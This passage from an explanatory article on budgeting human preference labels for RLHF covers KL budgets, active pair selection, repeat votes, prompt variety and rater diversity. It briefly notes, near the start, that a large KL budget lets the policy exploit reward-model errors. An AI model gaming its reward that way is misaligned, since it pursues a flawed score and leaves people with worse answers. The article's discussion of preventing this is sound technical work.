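| 1,000 | 13% lower | 2.3 lower | One tenth |
| 10,000 | – | – | – |
| 100,000 | 12% higher | 2.3 higher | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 22% higher | 4.6 higher | 100 times |

The KL column comes from setting the two limits equal, which gives K of about log(pM). A smaller KL budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one lets the policy start to exploit the reward model's errors. A developer with less data should therefore tune less. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is roughly log N − 1, so the suitable N grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

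These are relative figures because nobody knows p for a real dataset. They also don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A developer can save the policy at several KL divergences, have raters compare the answers, and keep the version whose answers the raters prefer. A team that reuses the KL setting from a project with ten times as much data will probably optimize the policy too far against its reward model.

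### Choosing which pairs to label

All of these results are for pairs chosen without regard to what the reward model had already learned. Developers may need fewer labels if they pick the pairs during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

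The reward model has 100 extra output networks for finding informative pairs. Each is the sum of a small network that learns from the labels and another whose random starting values never change. The fixed networks make the 100 outputs differ until there is enough data to bring them into agreement. The extra networks add well under 5% to the parameter count.

For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 networks estimates the probability that a rater would choose the first answer in a pair, and the method selects the pair with the most variance in these estimates for labelling. If all 100 networks give 50%, the variance is zero, and another label would improve their predictions little because they all already predict a toss-up. If half give 10% and half give 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer. For a prompt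 about the sentiment of a sentence, the method selected "positive" against "Neutral" rather than "Positive" against "Positive sentiment".

The tenfold saving comes partly from the choice of pairs and partly from updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, so that raters always judge recent answers. Asghari and colleagues found that this kind of online training helped considerably even with randomly chosen pairs.

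The raters were also simulated, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The same model supplied the labels and judged the final policies. Its labels reflect one fixed set of preferences and contain no errors from fatigue. With real raters, the method might spend part of its budget on pairs where people disagree because they want different things.

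The paper's projected 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves, which suggested that a million labels chosen their way would match a billion ordinary ones. They collected one label for each of 200,000 training prompts, so the curve for ordinary training extends to 5,000 times as much data as they used.

Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They ran online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that choosing pairs actively did not consistently improve win rate over choosing them at random. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training. Its one clear benefit was on a small Gemma model, where it prevented the collapse in general ability that random selection sometimes led to.

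The two results are compatible. Oh and colleagues compared two kinds of online training, so both already benefited from fresh answers. They also used a different selection rule, the only one they tested. It favoured prompts on which the policy's output was most uncertain, then pairs with the widest predicted margin. It did not account for uncertainty in the reward estimates.

Researchers also disagree about whether to label pairs with large or small predicted gaps in quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour large gaps and report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends small gaps, and spending more in the early rounds. A close pair can teach a reward model more, whereas a clear contrast may give the policy a better example to learn from. But the 2024 recommendation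 rests on simulated labels and assumes that every pair costs the same to label, when people take longer over close pairs and disagree about them more.

Whatever rule a developer uses to choose pairs for labelling, some labels should go to randomly chosen pairs. Actively chosen pairs are unusual by design, so developers can't use them to measure how accurate the reward model is overall or how often people prefer a given style. These pairs also reflect one model's uncertainties, which may make them less useful for training its successor.

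### More pairs or more votes on each pair?

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels and each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters may have done. The labels could cover 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' rule for flipped labels, a comparison with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. At a 16% error rate that is 0.46, so 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,390 clean ones. A majority vote of three raters is right 93% of the time and worth 0.74 of a clean label, so the 1,000 pairs are worth about 740.

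By this measure, labelling new pairs is better than collecting repeat labels at any error rate, as long as raters err independently. A majority vote of three raters is worth at most 2.25 times as much as a single label but costs three times as much. Training on all three votes instead of the majority would recover some of the difference, because a 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote. The noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues also suggest that single labels are adequate for training, since gains kept growing even with a third of the labels reversed.

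Training repeatedly on pairs with only one label each makes a model overconfident, and accuracy measured against single labels is hard to interpret. It makes sense to buy one label per pair for most of the training data and several per pair for the test set. Several labels are also worthwhile where a wrong label would be dangerous, or where the developer plans to train for more than one epoch.

### More prompts, answers or raters?

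A developer can get more pairs by writing new prompts or by generating more answers to existing ones. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found that more varied prompts improved a reward model more than additional answers per prompt did. They tested this with best-of-N sampling on reasoning tasks, where many labels record whether an answer is correct, so the result may not hold for matters of taste.

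*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found a similar result for search engines. It kept the number of relevance labels fixed and spread them over all the queries, half of them, a third or a quarter. The more queries the labels covered, the better the system was at putting a relevant passage near the top.

Additional answers to the same prompt take less time to judge, because the rater reads the prompt only once. But the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are far from independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A complete ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could provide.

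For test sets, the best split between prompts and answers per prompt depends on how the developer will use the reward model. According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), spending a fixed budget on more answers per prompt makes a test better at predicting best-of-N results, though the benefit soon fades. For PPO it makes no significant difference.

Hou and colleagues found that the largest gain in policy training came from having the policy write four answers per prompt instead of one, with smaller gains up to 16. Training on more prompts raised the reward but soon added little to actual performance. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model and using a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

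Variety among raters is easy to neglect. Skywork's human labels came from fewer than 20 trained annotators, according to Liu and colleagues, so each produced several thousand on average. That is probably enough people for checking code but too few for learning about taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. An estimate of that share from 20 raters has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, however many labels each person provides. Spreading the same number of labels across 400 raters reduces it to 1.9 points.

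### When to stop buying labels

A developer can decide what to buy next with four measurements:

1. **Set aside a test set.** Have at least two people label each of about 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. None of these people should have labelled training data.
2. **Plot accuracy against the logarithm of data size.** Train separate reward models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons. Test every model on the same pairs.
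3. **Compare the result with the agreement ceiling.** Estimate the ceiling from how often the test set's raters agree with one another. It will be a range, such as 73–84% for InstructGPT's raters.
4. **Look for a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.** Compare accuracy on the test set with accuracy on new comparisons by the training raters, using the same mix of prompts. Do the same for unfamiliar prompts and source models.

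It is important to test the full range of dataset sizes because the gain from one doubling may be too small to detect. If two reward models rank 20% of the 2,000 test pairs differently, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points. A gain of 1.1 points would fall within that margin, while the 3.3 points expected from three doublings would probably be detectable.

| Result | What to buy or change |
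|---|---|
| Accuracy is still rising, well below the ceiling, with little gap | More labels of the same kind, if the next doubling is worth its price |
| Accuracy is lower on new raters, prompts or source models | Labels from more raters, or on more varied prompts and answers |
| Accuracy is close to the ceiling | Repeat labels on a sample, to find out whether raters are making mistakes or want different things |
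| Accuracy is flat, well below the ceiling, with little gap | A larger reward model, or clearer instructions for raters |
| Accuracy is good but people don't prefer the tuned policy | Comparisons of the policy's latest answers, and a smaller KL budget |

The fourth result is the hardest to interpret because the true ceiling may be near the bottom of its range. If it is, the disagreement would be concentrated on certain pairs, and collecting five or more votes on a few hundred test pairs would show this.

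A developer can choose between two kinds of label with a small trial, training one reward model on 5,000 labels of the existing kind and another on 5,000 of the new kind, then testing both on the same pairs. Adding a few thousand of each to a large dataset won't reveal much, because the gain would be so small. At 1.1 points per doubling, adding 5,000 comparisons to 64,000 would raise accuracy by about 0.1 points.
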